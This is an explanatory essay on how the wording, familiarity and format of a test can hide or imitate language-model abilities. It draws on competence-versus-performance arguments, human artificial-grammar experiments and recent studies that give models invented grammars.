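# Separating the effects of how a test is written from the limits of what a language model can do

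## How the form of a test can hide or imitate an ability

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Researchers find out what such a model can do mostly by giving it problems and counting the right answers, but that count also depends on each problem's *encoding*, meaning the words, symbols, spelling and layout used to present it. A model can fail a problem it would otherwise have solved because the encoding is awkward. It can also answer correctly without having the ability being tested, if the encoding is familiar because the same problem or a close variant appeared in its training text. Psychologists, linguists and computer scientists have designed experiments to tell these cases apart. Most of these experiments change how a problem looks, or what its rules are, and keep the rest the same.

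A puzzle about a queue is enough to show the idea.

| Form | The puzzle | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar words | Amy is in front of Bob. Bob is in front of Carl. Carl is in front of Dan. They are queueing in a shop. Whose turn comes first? | Amy |
| Random names | Vosk is in front of Tirn. Tirn is in front of Quab. Quab is in front of Lerd. They are queueing in a shop. Whose turn comes first? | Vosk |
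| Altered rule | The Amy puzzle again, with one more sentence: "This shop serves its queue from the back." | Dan |
| Unfamiliar notation | Two solved examples, "R/S, S/T: T" and "G/H, K/G: H", and then a new case, "D/C, B/A, C/B". | A |

A right answer to either puzzle shows very little, since a program that always picked the first name in the text would get both right. Random names do rule out the possibility that the model had stored the answer to the Amy puzzle. A model that passes with Amy and fails with Vosk may rely on the usual names, or it may have trouble keeping odd strings apart.

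With the altered rule, picking the first name no longer works. A model that still answers "Amy" may be defaulting to the ordinary rule, or it may have missed the extra sentence. An easier question, such as whether this shop serves the front or the back of the queue first, helps to distinguish the two. This is called a *comprehension check*, and *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) includes one for each of its tasks with changed rules.

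In the fourth puzzle, the slash puts the second letter ahead of the first, so the queue is again A, B, C, D. A model that can order people could still fail here because it didn't work out what the slash means. A correct answer does not prove that the model can order people either, because A is the only letter that never appears before a slash, and a solver can find it that way without reconstructing the queue.

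### What goes into a score

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into *tokens*, units that are often shorter than a word, before the model receives it. A common name is usually a single token and an invented name is usually several, so renaming Amy changes the input in ways that a human reader would not notice.

A model gets its abilities from training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that the model can predict an enormous body of text. If that text included the test questions or their answers, the test suffers from *contamination*. *Familiarity* is a broader term for how common a kind of task, symbol or format is in the training data, even when the exact question is absent. Puzzles about people in queues are familiar even if this one has never appeared online, but the slash notation is unfamiliar, so the model has to learn it from the two solved examples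 in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Many recent systems are also *reasoning models*, which are trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Users can often limit the chain's length.

A score therefore depends on the model's *capability*, which is what it can do on a kind of problem, given stated resources and a fair chance to show it. It also depends on the encoding, familiarity, whether the model understood the instructions, and *elicitation* (the prompt, examples, tools, answer format and computing budget the tester used to bring the capability out).

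*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) shows how much these other factors can matter, using what amounts to a scaled-up queue puzzle. A program draws a hidden order of between 4 and 1,024 names, states every neighbouring pair in shuffled order, and asks a yes-or-no question about the two ends. It then writes out the same hidden orders in different vocabularies. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 93.1% with "front" and "behind" but 70.9% with "left" and "right", although the logic was identical. With "left" and "right" it answered "yes" to 78% of the questions when only half called for it, so at least part of the drop looks like a bias towards answering "yes". Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did better with "left" and "right" (86.2%) than with "front" and "behind" (81.4%), which makes it hard to call either vocabulary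 the difficult one. Qwen also scored 87.1% with invented comparative words, but its accuracy on puzzles reworded with invented direction words was 54.6%, barely better than guessing, even though the prompt explained how each word related to its opposite.

Elicitation made as large a difference. On identical prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 77.1% on the front/behind puzzles with reasoning off and 99.9% with reasoning set to high. Someone who tested only the first setting would have reported a weakness that the second removed. With reasoning on and a limit of about 24,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B got nearly all of its finished answers right, but its score fell to 87.0% when unfinished answers counted as wrong. Which of these two scores is appropriate depends on what the tester wants to know.

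High scores need the same suspicion. In a separate batch with 2,048 names, GPT-5.4 at high effort scored 94.0% on the original wording and 65.0% on an equivalent one. (That batch also used a different mix of wordings, so length may not explain the whole drop.) An average can even conceal this sort of instability altogether. Take two wordings of each puzzle, and let R be the share of puzzles with both answers right, D the share with both wrong and U the share with exactly one right. Then

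R + D + U = 1, and mean accuracy = R + U/2.

GPT-5-mini had similar scores on the two wordings, 70.0% and 72.0%, but U, the share of puzzles it got right in only one wording, was 32.9%. It got both versions right only 54.6% of the time. Jiang and Zhai conclude, correctly it seems, that a finite test can expose failures to apply a rule reliably, but no finite run of successes can certify that a model will apply the rule everywhere.

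The answer format can also lower a model's score. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared two ways of testing grammar. One showed a model two sentences and asked which was more grammatical. The other checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. They also compared writing out an answer with choosing from a fixed list. Across 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion weights, from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral families, the less demanding method generally gave the better score, and the gap tended to be wider for smaller models. The link with size was statistically significant in three of the four kinds of task. Those models are now old and small, but the finding still matters for comparisons, because when two models score differently on an awkward format, the difference may partly reflect how well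 each handles the format.

Hu and Frank distinguish such *task demands* from difficulty. Using bigger numbers makes an addition problem more difficult, while putting the same numbers in a story adds a demand unrelated to addition.

### Competence and performance

Linguists first met this problem in studying people. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what a speaker knows of a language, from *performance*, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. Someone who easily understands "the dog barked" may fail to understand a sentence with several clauses nested inside it because it overloads their memory, even though they know the grammar. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply the same distinction when they judge machines.

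His best examples come from psychology, where researchers used the distinction to design experiments. Babies drop their toys, perhaps because they do not know that unsupported things fall, or perhaps because their hands are clumsy. To test this without requiring infants to use their hands, experimenters showed them objects that either rested on a surface or floated in the air, and the infants stared longer at the floating ones. The same kind of experiment can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not start to speak, possibly because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Because signing does not require a vocal tract, this result made the conclusion that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language safer, though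 still not certain.

Firestone calls tests that allow for such constraints "species-fair", and gives examples of both outcomes from image-recognition networks of the 2010s. One network labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which seemed bizarre. But when experimenters made people choose from a limited list of labels too, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. In another case, nine networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, and none of the obvious alternative explanations applied.

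Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish competence from performance without settling whether it is fair to speak of a language model's "knowledge". They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard in the experiment. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because of panic.

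Task demands, a tight computing budget and interference inside the network can each hide a model's ability, much as panic can hide a person's. For example, small networks learning a form of clock arithmetic had already formed a general method while memorised answers were still spoiling their test results. Unequal test conditions can also distort comparisons between models and people. An early study found that people beat language models at tracking which verb belongs to which noun in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models he tested did as well as people or better.

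If every failure is attributed to performance rather than competence, no result could show that a model lacks an ability. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) offers a reasonable rule that a failure shows a missing capacity only when no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having that capacity. The rival explanation needs its own evidence, which usually comes from removing the suspected obstacle and seeing whether the score recovers. People should also be able to meet the standard set for models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against demanding near-perfect accuracy from models while excusing human mistakes as slips. It adds that if the gap between human competence and performance is smaller than linguists usually assume, human errors should count too.

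All this suggests defining a *capability limit* strictly, as a failure that persists across reasonable encodings, instructions, answer formats and resources. A single low score is a reason to look for such a limit, but it isn't enough to establish one.

### Renaming, changed rules and new systems

Wu and colleagues treat a task as a function f. The right answer is f(x, w), where x is the particular problem and w is the "world", meaning the rules and conventions under which the problem has that answer. This notation helps distinguish three manipulations that are easy to confuse.

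*Symbol remapping* replaces names or characters one for one without changing the structure of the problem or its solution. If r is the renaming, then f(r(x), w) = r(f(x, w)). For example, if r changes Amy to Vosk and the old answer was Amy, the new answer is Vosk. Mystery Blocksworld, a block-stacking problem in disguised vocabulary, is a well-known case. A model that solves the problem by its structure should score about the same as before, provided that it can read the new symbols. The test is weakened by *re-identification*, in which a model may recognise the old problem under its new names, translate it back and recall the answer. Wu and colleagues noted this risk in their own logic puzzles, where a model could turn "headphones" back into "dogs" and then reason as usual.

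A *counterfactual variant* keeps the problem but changes the world in which it is posed, from w to w′. The task in its usual form is the *default version*. The general procedure is the same in both, but the correct answers differ. For example, the answer changes from Amy to Dan, or a sum has a different result in base 9. A model that recalls the stored answer will therefore be wrong. The design cannot guarantee that the two versions are equally difficult, and Wu and colleagues concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. The comparison also requires a default score well above zero. If the score is already near zero, changing the rules cannot lower it noticeably, which is called a *floor effect*.

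An artificial grammar goes further by giving the solver a system to learn. The solver receives rules or examples, as with the slashes, and must work out w before answering. It is therefore unlikely to recall the exact answer, but the test measures learning and use together, so a wrong answer may come from a failure in either.

### Two directions of error

A tester can overestimate a model's skill at repairing programs when the model reproduces a published repair from memory. A tester can also underestimate that skill when the model writes a working repair but fails the test because the grading software requires a function name that the task description doesn't include.

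SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects, could both hide an ability and imitate one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems, or about 82, which is a sixth of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, and that Gemini could do this when given only a problem's identification number.

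In this benchmark, the two errors compounded each other. One hidden test required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved that problem, and in its written reasoning it recalled roughly which release of the software had introduced the parameter. An equally skilled programmer without that memory would probably have failed.

Millière and Rathkopf observe that people who study language models almost always use the competence–performance distinction to discount successes and seldom to question failures. They suspect that this habit comes from a reasonable wish to avoid treating machines as human. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a failure worth questioning, on a test that asked what a character in a story wrongly believes. A base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, may be unable to answer in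 the required format but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to the possible endings.

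## Artificial-grammar experiments with people

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber began to study whether people can learn the rules of an invented language just by looking at examples. Participants usually do better than chance at telling strings of letters that follow the rules from strings that break them, yet they can say little about the rules. Reber concluded that they learn the rules unconsciously. Other psychologists then spent decades looking for simpler ways participants could get the same scores.

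### Reber's design

The rules form a *finite-state grammar*, which works like a map of junctions joined by one-way paths, each labeled with a letter. Writing down the letters along any route from the start to an exit produces a grammatical string. Reber and a colleague used the grammar below in 1978, and many later experimenters reused it.

| Junction | Permitted moves |
|---|---|
| Start | Write M and go to A, or write V and go to B |
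| A | Write T and stay at A, or write V and go to C |
| B | Write X and go to either A or D |
| C | Stop, or write T and stop, or write R and go to B |
| D | Stop, or write R and stay at D, or write M and stop |

A path that goes to A, stays there for two Ts and then passes through C and B to D gives MTTVRX. Other paths give VXM, VXVT and MVT. TTVT is illegal because no string can start with T, and VXX is illegal because X never follows X. VRX is illegal because an opening V leads to B, where the only permitted letter is X. This fault is harder to spot because both of the string's pairs, VR and RX, occur in legal strings such as MVRX.

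Participants study a set of grammatical strings, often believing they are taking a memory test. The experimenter then tells them that the strings followed rules and asks them to judge whether new strings are grammatical. Usually half are, so guessing gives 50%. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, ran a typical version with French psychology students, who studied 20 strings for ten minutes. Students whose instructions steered them away from looking for rules scored 63.3%, which was not significantly different from the 60.2% scored by students whose instructions encouraged it.

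### Familiar pairs

Perruchet and Pacteau suspected that the students had only noticed which letters appeared next to each other. Someone who knew only the legal pairs and the legal first letters could correctly judge every string in that test except one, VRRRM. A good score was therefore almost no evidence that a student had learned the grammar as a whole.

To test how well people could do from knowing pairs alone, the researchers gave a third group a list of 51 separate letter pairs to study instead of whole strings. Excluding test items with an illegal first letter, which this group could not have spotted, the pairs group scored 61.0% and the students who had studied whole strings scored 59.3%. The comparison slightly favored the pairs group, because it was told that half of the test strings consisted entirely of pairs from the list. The result shows that knowing pairs is enough for a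 typical score, but the students who studied whole strings may still have known more.

A second experiment looked for that extra knowledge. All the students studied strings, but half of the ungrammatical test strings contained an illegal pair and the other half had a legal pair in the wrong place, as VRX does. Perruchet and Pacteau scored each student by

D = percentage of ungrammatical strings rejected − percentage of grammatical strings rejected,

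which averages zero for anyone who guesses, however often they say no. D was 19.6 for illegal pairs and only 7.0 for misplaced ones. Students who had studied scrambled strings scored about zero on both. The trained students had evidently learned a little about position, and most of it seemed to concern the first pair in the string.

### Similar strings and chunk strength

Lee Brooks and John Vokey proposed instead that people compare each new string with particular strings they remember. Someone who remembers MTVVVM would accept MXVVVM because only one letter differs. *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning* (Redington and Chater, 1996) reports that participants were more likely to accept strings that closely resembled a training string. But similar strings also share most of their letter pairs and triples, so the familiarity of these fragments could also explain the result. In 1994, Barbara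 Knowlton and Larry Squire made the fragments equally familiar in similar and dissimilar strings, and the effect of similarity disappeared.

They measured familiarity by *chunk strength*, which is the average number of times each pair and triple of neighbouring letters in a test string occurs in the training strings. The counts below come from the standard list of 20 training strings for the grammar above.

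| Test string | Occurrences in training | Chunk strength |
|---|---|---|
| VRX (ungrammatical) | VR 10, RX 10, VRX 10 | 30/3 = 10 |
| MVT (grammatical) | MV 5, VT 5, MVT 0 | 10/3 ≈ 3.3 |

A participant who relies on familiar chunks will prefer VRX to MVT, while one who knows the grammar will prefer MVT. In most tests, both strategies lead to the same choice, because breaking a rule usually creates a chunk that never occurred in training.

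*Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition of Both Abstract and Exemplar-Specific Information* (Knowlton and Squire, 1996) separated the strategies with a test of 32 strings, eight for each combination of grammatical or ungrammatical and high or low chunk strength. Average chunk strength was nearly the same for grammatical (7.2) and ungrammatical (7.0) strings. Eighteen people with normal memory accepted the following shares of the strings.

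| | High chunk strength | Low chunk strength |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 64.6% | 62.5% |
| Ungrammatical | 54.9% | 28.1% |

Participants accepted grammatical strings more often than ungrammatical ones, even though the chunks in both were about equally familiar on average, so average chunk strength cannot fully explain their judgments. Chunk strength still had a large effect on how often they accepted ungrammatical strings. They accepted an ungrammatical string 60.0% of the time, almost as often as a grammatical one, when it had high chunk strength and its only fault was a legal chunk in the wrong place. Knowlton and Squire acknowledge that people may have learned chunks longer than three letters, which their measure leaves out.

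### Changing the letters

If people learn something more abstract than chunks, they should be able to use it when the letters change. In a *transfer test*, participants study strings written in one set of letters, then judge whether strings written in another set follow the same grammar. This is a form of symbol remapping, except that nobody tells participants which new letter stands for which old one. They can't directly use the chunks they studied, because none of them appears in the test.

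Knowlton and Squire tested 14 people with normal memory on two pairs of grammars. When the letters stayed the same, participants scored 59.9% on one pair and 65.5% on the other. With new letters, they scored 56.1% and 60.7%. The scores fell but stayed above chance, and Knowlton and Squire concluded that people learn both specific chunks and something abstract.

That abstract knowledge need not be knowledge of the grammar, however. Some features of a string, especially its pattern of repetitions, stay the same when its letters are changed. MTT and BDD, for example, both have the form ABB. Brooks and Vokey suggested that people make an *abstract analogy* between whole strings. BDCCCB has no letter in common with MTVVVM, but in both strings the third letter appears three times in a row and the last letter matches the first. Someone who remembers MTVVVM can notice this similarity during the test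 without having learned any rule.

An even cruder strategy can produce a typical transfer score, which is usually between 55% and 60%. Redington and Chater point out that in the standard materials the first two letters of a grammatical string always differ. Four of the 25 ungrammatical test strings start with a doubled letter. A participant who rejects those four and accepts everything else gets 29 of the 50 strings right, or 58%. They also showed that a simple model that stores only pairs and triples of letters, and abstracts during the test, can transfer considerably better than people do.

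In *The basis of transfer in artificial grammar learning*, Gómez, Gerken and Schvaneveldt (2000) tested the role of repetition by training people on grammars with and without repeated elements. Participants learned a good deal about which elements follow which in the original vocabulary, but the researchers found transfer to a new vocabulary only when the grammar had repetitions.

In *The transfer effect in artificial grammar learning* (1999), Richard Tunney and Gerry Altmann removed a cue from the materials of an earlier transfer experiment, and participants could no longer tell grammatical sequences from ungrammatical ones in the new vocabulary. Their later paper, *Two modes of transfer in artificial grammar learning* (2001), reports some transfer even when the order of elements was the only cue. Changing how often elements occurred impaired this kind of transfer but left transfer based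 on repetition patterns relatively unaffected. People can probably use either order or repetition patterns, but a transfer score alone is not enough to tell which they used.

### What untrained people score

A score as low as 57% suggests learning only if untrained people would score about 50%, but Redington and Chater cite untrained groups that scored 56%, 57% and 60%. Rolf Reber (not Arthur Reber) and Perruchet collected results from 16 untrained groups in *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning* (2003). The groups averaged 50.4%, but individual groups ranged from 45% to 60%.

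Untrained people do not answer at random. In Reber and Perruchet's experiments, they tended to reject strings with doubled letters, perhaps because the pattern seemed too obvious to be the one the experimenter had in mind. They also tended to accept strings with few different letters. If such features are more common in either the grammatical or the ungrammatical strings, an untrained group will score above or below 50%.

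Reber and Perruchet object to subtracting the untrained group's score from the trained group's as a correction, because this assumes that both groups have the same biases. In their data, training largely removed those biases. The choice of control group could also reverse the conclusion. Participants who had studied grammatical strings scored 55.3%, significantly better than the 48.8% of an untrained group. But their score did not differ significantly from that of a group that had studied scrambled versions of those strings (53.9%) or one that had studied random strings (59.2%).

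Dienes and Altmann (2003), in *Measuring learning using an untrained control group*, defend the usual comparison between trained and untrained groups. They view learning as replacing one set of biases with another that fits the grammar better, so a trained group that outscores an untrained one has learned. To find out what people learned, they recommend a regression analysis of which features of the strings predict the participants' answers.

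Perruchet and Reber (2003), in *Why untrained control groups provide invalid baselines*, answered with an invented example. The grammar's only rule is that the middle letter of a three-letter string must be T or L. Untrained participants reject any string with a doubled letter. In one test of ten strings, three of the five grammatical strings and two of the five ungrammatical ones contain a double, so they get four right, or 40%. Swapping two letters that don't matter to the grammar puts doubles in two grammatical strings and three ungrammatical ones, which raises the score to 60%. If trained participants have lost the bias but learned nothing about the middle letter, they score 50% on both tests. Subtracting the untrained score then shows learning on the first test and the opposite on the second. The example seems to rule out relying on the subtraction alone. Regression can help, but only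 if the experimenter has thought of the relevant features, as Dienes and Altmann admit.

### Knowledge that people cannot report

Whether what people learn in these experiments is unconscious matters here because the answer depends on how the experimenter tests for it. Someone may recognise a pair without being able to state a rule. *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge* observes that researchers who call the knowledge inaccessible typically ask people to describe it, while their critics use tests closer to recognition.

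Perruchet and Pacteau asked 58 students to rate how sure they were that they had seen each of the 25 possible pairs. They then simulated a judge who rejects any string containing an unrecognised pair. The simulation gave a D of 18.9 on the standard test, close to real participants' 17.2, although Perruchet and Pacteau had adjusted the cut-off for recognition to each student's ratings. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, likewise found that people's judgments of isolated parts of strings could account for their scores.

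Conscious memory for chunks may be enough to judge strings without being necessary. Knowlton and Squire tested patients with amnesia, who recognised chunks from training only 57.7% of the time, against 67.4% for people with normal memory. In the balanced test, 11 such patients nonetheless judged strings almost exactly as the comparison group did. In the transfer experiment, amnesic patients scored about three percentage points lower overall, but both groups stayed above chance with new letters. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, also cites an experiment in which people who said they were only guessing got 65% right, so an experimenter who relied on what they could explain would have underestimated them.

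### Controls that came out of these disputes

- Keep the training strings out of the test. In the standard materials, five of the 25 grammatical test strings also appear in the training list, an early case of contamination. *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior* notes that studies of computer models sometimes had substantial overlap too, and that the models trained on far more examples than people see.
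- Match grammatical and ungrammatical strings for chunk strength, or vary the two independently. *Implicit structured sequence learning* also calculates chunk strength separately for the ends of strings, which people tend to remember well.
- Include ungrammatical strings in which every pair is legal but one is in the wrong place.
- In transfer tests, match the repetition patterns of the two kinds of string, or use a grammar without repetitions.
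- Give the control group some training. Perruchet and Reber recommend material as close as possible to the real strings, such as scrambled versions of them. They consider Redington and Chater's crossover design more elegant. In a crossover, two groups learn different grammars and judge the same strings, so that what is grammatical for one group is ungrammatical for the other and any general preference cancels out.
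- Use a second way of measuring what people know. *Assessing serial recall as a measure of artificial grammar learning* points out that asking for judgments of grammaticality prompts people to search for rules. Asking them to repeat sequences avoids that prompt, since people who have learned the common chunks should find predictable sequences easier to recall.

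## Artificial grammars given to language models

An experimenter can give a language model a grammar in three ways. The first adapts Reber's method by putting legal strings in a prompt and leaving the model to find the rules. The second is to state the rules in the prompt, so that the model only has to apply them. The third is to train the model on strings from the language, which changes its weights. Failure means something different in each case, although people often describe all three as "learning a grammar". A model that sees only examples may fail to find the rules or fail to use them. If the prompt states the rules, the likely causes of failure are mistakes in applying them or too little computation. Training experiments mostly show what a type of network learns easily, which may differ from what an already trained model can pick up from a prompt.

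### Human experiments repeated with GPT-4o and o3-mini

In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, on three experiments designed for people. They ran o3-mini, a reasoning model, at its low effort setting.

In one experiment on plurals, short stories introduced nine invented nouns, such as "mawg" and "glim". Some took the regular plural ending "-ka", and each of the others had its own ending. The model then had to supply plurals for six new nouns. The table gives the share of these plurals that ended in "-ka" and how common that ending had been in the original learning material.

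| | Five regular nouns, four exceptions | Three regular nouns, six exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Plurals in "-ka" during learning | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Adults | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

Adults used "-ka" about as often as they had met it, and so did o3-mini. Children seemed to adopt "-ka" as a rule when most nouns took it and to drop it otherwise. GPT-4o's use of "-ka" also depended on how many nouns were regular, but it used the ending much less than children did in both versions. When asked afterwards, GPT-4o did not identify "-ka" as the regular ending in any of its 30 runs, while o3-mini did in 17. These runs are weaker evidence than the same number of people would be, because the 15 runs of each version used only three story orders, and Ma and Xu set GPT-4o to vary its answers as little as possible.

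Another experiment used four-word sentences. In one version, the marker "alt" goes before words such as "deech" and "tasp", and "erd" goes before words such as "hift" and "ghope". Each sentence contains one "alt" phrase and one "erd" phrase, in either order, so "alt deech erd hift" and "erd hift alt deech" are both grammatical. "Alt hift erd deech" is ungrammatical because each marker is before the wrong kind of word. A second version had four markers and fewer other words. The models saw 24 example sentences, then judged 96 more as "correct" or "incorrect" without feedback. Half of the 96 were grammatical.

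Neither model accepted a single ungrammatical sentence. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the grammatical ones and o3-mini accepted almost none.

### Sensitivity and response bias

GPT-4o's accuracy in this experiment was therefore about 80%, between the 84% and 75% that people scored on the two versions. But people made the opposite kind of mistake, accepting most grammatical sentences and also many ungrammatical ones, usually those with mismatched markers.

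*Signal detection theory* separates how well a judge can tell two kinds of item apart (*sensitivity*) from how readily the judge says "yes" (*response bias*). It assumes that each sentence produces some amount of evidence that it is grammatical. Grammatical sentences produce more on average, but the two sets overlap, and the judge says "correct" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Let H be the share of grammatical sentences accepted (hits) and F the share of ungrammatical sentences accepted (false alarms). If the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread for both sets, then

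d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two sets, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, gives the position of the cut-off. It is zero for an unbiased judge and positive for a cautious one.

GPT-4o had no false alarms, and z(0) is minus infinity. A common remedy is to count half a false alarm, which makes F = 0.5/48, or about 0.01. Then

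d′ = 0.25 − (−2.31) ≈ 2.6 and c = −½(0.25 − 2.31) ≈ 1.0.

The human figures below come from the average error counts that Ma and Xu reproduce from the original experiment.

| Judge | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, two markers | 93% | 26% | 2.1 | −0.4 |
| People, four markers | 89% | 39% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o, both versions | about 60% | 0% | about 2.6 | about 1.0 |
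| o3-mini, both versions | near 0% | 0% | no useful estimate | extremely cautious |

By this measure, GPT-4o distinguished the two kinds of sentence at least as well as people did, but it was much more biased against answering "correct". The 2.6 is a rough figure, since pooling all 20 runs before adding the half false alarm raises it to about 3.5. The high criterion may not reflect response bias alone. Some runs of GPT-4o described a rule that allowed only one of the two phrase orders, and anyone applying that rule would reject half of the grammatical sentences even without such a bias.

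GPT-4o's explanations were also worse than its judgments. It could not identify which markers went with which words or repair sentences with mismatched markers, even though it had rejected every sentence with that error. People in artificial-grammar experiments show a similar gap. Familiar chunks may explain GPT-4o's gap too, since every ungrammatical sentence contains a pair of neighbouring words that no grammatical sentence has.

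The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. Ma and Xu think that it memorised the examples instead of extracting rules. In some runs the model gave the same account, once writing that "a 'correct' sentence must match one of the examples". But it may have misunderstood the question, since it was never told that new sentences could be correct, or that half of them were. The grammar allows 72 sentences, so the 24 examples leave 48, which is also the number of grammatical sentences in the test. If those were the ones used, a model that took "correct" to mean "seen before" would have rejected all of them, whatever it had learned. o3-mini also repaired nearly all the faulty sentences, but it could have done that by copying an example, so this doesn't settle whether it had learned the rules.

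The third experiment used strings of letters from two finite-state grammars. This time the prompt stated that half of the strings were grammatical, and the model received feedback after every answer. Over 120 strings, both o3-mini and GPT-4o improved, and both did better on the simpler grammar, as people had. Feedback would have quickly corrected the idea that only old strings count as correct, though it also taught the model more about the grammar. Misunderstanding seems to me the more likely explanation for o3-mini's earlier result, but it is not proven. A better test would show one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence together and have the model choose which fits the language, so that a reluctance to say "correct" could not affect the score.

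### Languages drawn at random

Ma and Xu reused invented words and grammars from published experiments, which may have been in the models' training data. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) generates its languages at random to avoid favouring well-known ones. Each language is defined by a *finite automaton*, a machine that moves between a fixed number of hidden states as it reads letters. Each automaton has three states, reads the letters a, b and c, and outputs 1 or 0 depending on the state it reaches.

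Suppose that a, b and c stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the machine outputs 1 whenever the running total is divisible by three. A model might see

b0 c1 a1 b0 b0 b?

The total is now 6, so the answer is 1. But the previous time a b followed a 0, the output was 0. The last output is not enough to determine the answer, because 0 can mean either of two hidden states. In the actual task, the model saw 30 letters and the first 29 outputs. A second task showed it 30 legal strings and asked it to complete a new one.

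Gupta and colleagues compared 25 models with *n-gram* programs, which look for earlier occurrences of the last few symbols and copy whatever came next. A 4-gram program uses the last three symbols. Such a program resembles a person who has learned only which chunks are familiar. The scores below are averages over many machines, and each model's score comes from the better of two prompts.

| | Predicting the last output | Completing a string |
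|---|---|---|
| Search through all three-state machines | 96.4% | 100.0% |
| 6-gram program | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| 4-gram program | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 77.9% |
| o3-mini | 74.7% | 81.1% |
| Same answer every time, or random letters | 68.9% | 53.3% |

The 4-gram program beat all 25 models on both tasks. Gupta and colleagues infer that language models have learned particular languages without acquiring a general theory of language.

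A control in the same study suggests a narrower conclusion for GPT-5. When the prompt said that a three-state machine had produced the sequence, GPT-5's accuracy at predicting the last output rose from 83.6% to 96.7%, matching the exhaustive search. It did about as well (96.6%) when the prompt described the machine as a house with coloured rooms and portals. The house version also raised o3-mini's accuracy from 74.7% to 92.4%, but didn't improve GPT-4o's. GPT-5 could evidently work out the hidden machine once the prompt told it what kind of structure to look for. The n-gram programs didn't need this information because a programmer had already chosen the kind of pattern they would use.

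This control worked less well for string completion. GPT-5 reached 87.5% with the house story, 66.0% with the technical description, and 77.9% with no explanation in the prompt. All the GPT-5 figures come from only 30 machines.

The average score on the machine that adds up letters can also mislead, because in five-ninths of cases the last output and the new letter are enough to determine the answer. An a leaves the output unchanged, and a b or c always turns a 1 into a 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the house story, got 93.5% of these cases right, but only 43.8% of the rest, which require keeping track of the hidden state. The 6-gram program scored 97.3% on the first group and 60.7% on the second. None of Claude's 1,000 written solutions mentioned a sum.

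### Rules stated in the prompt

A *context-free grammar* builds strings by replacing symbols. For example, the rules S → A B, A → x, B → B B and B → y can turn S into xy, xyy, xyyy and so on, but never yx. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave models much larger grammars of this kind and asked whether each grammar could produce a given string. They generated 200 grammars, some with nearly 500 rules that, like S → A B, replace one symbol with two, and tested strings of up to 50 symbols.

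The best of the eight models, OpenAI's o3, scored 70.4%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4.1-mini scored 63.4%, o4-mini 59.2% and GPT-4.1 53.9%. The two small Gemma 3 models and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored just under 50%. Several models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all of them fell to about chance on the largest grammars.

Response bias also affected these results. GPT-4.1-mini accepted more strings as they grew longer, until it accepted nearly all of them, while GPT-4.1 rejected most strings regardless of length. With unequal numbers of legal and illegal strings, either bias could have produced a respectable raw score, so Petty and colleagues gave the two kinds equal weight. They also averaged within each length first, because some grammars produce few strings of a given length.

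The models' use of computation helps explain their failures. The number of written steps a general solution requires grows at least as fast as G × L^1.7, for G rules and a string of length L. For 500 rules and 50 symbols, that is about 390,000 steps, ignoring constant factors that could change the figure greatly. Petty and colleagues capped the open models at 4,096 tokens per answer, so those models may have been unable to solve the hardest problems no matter how well they understood them.

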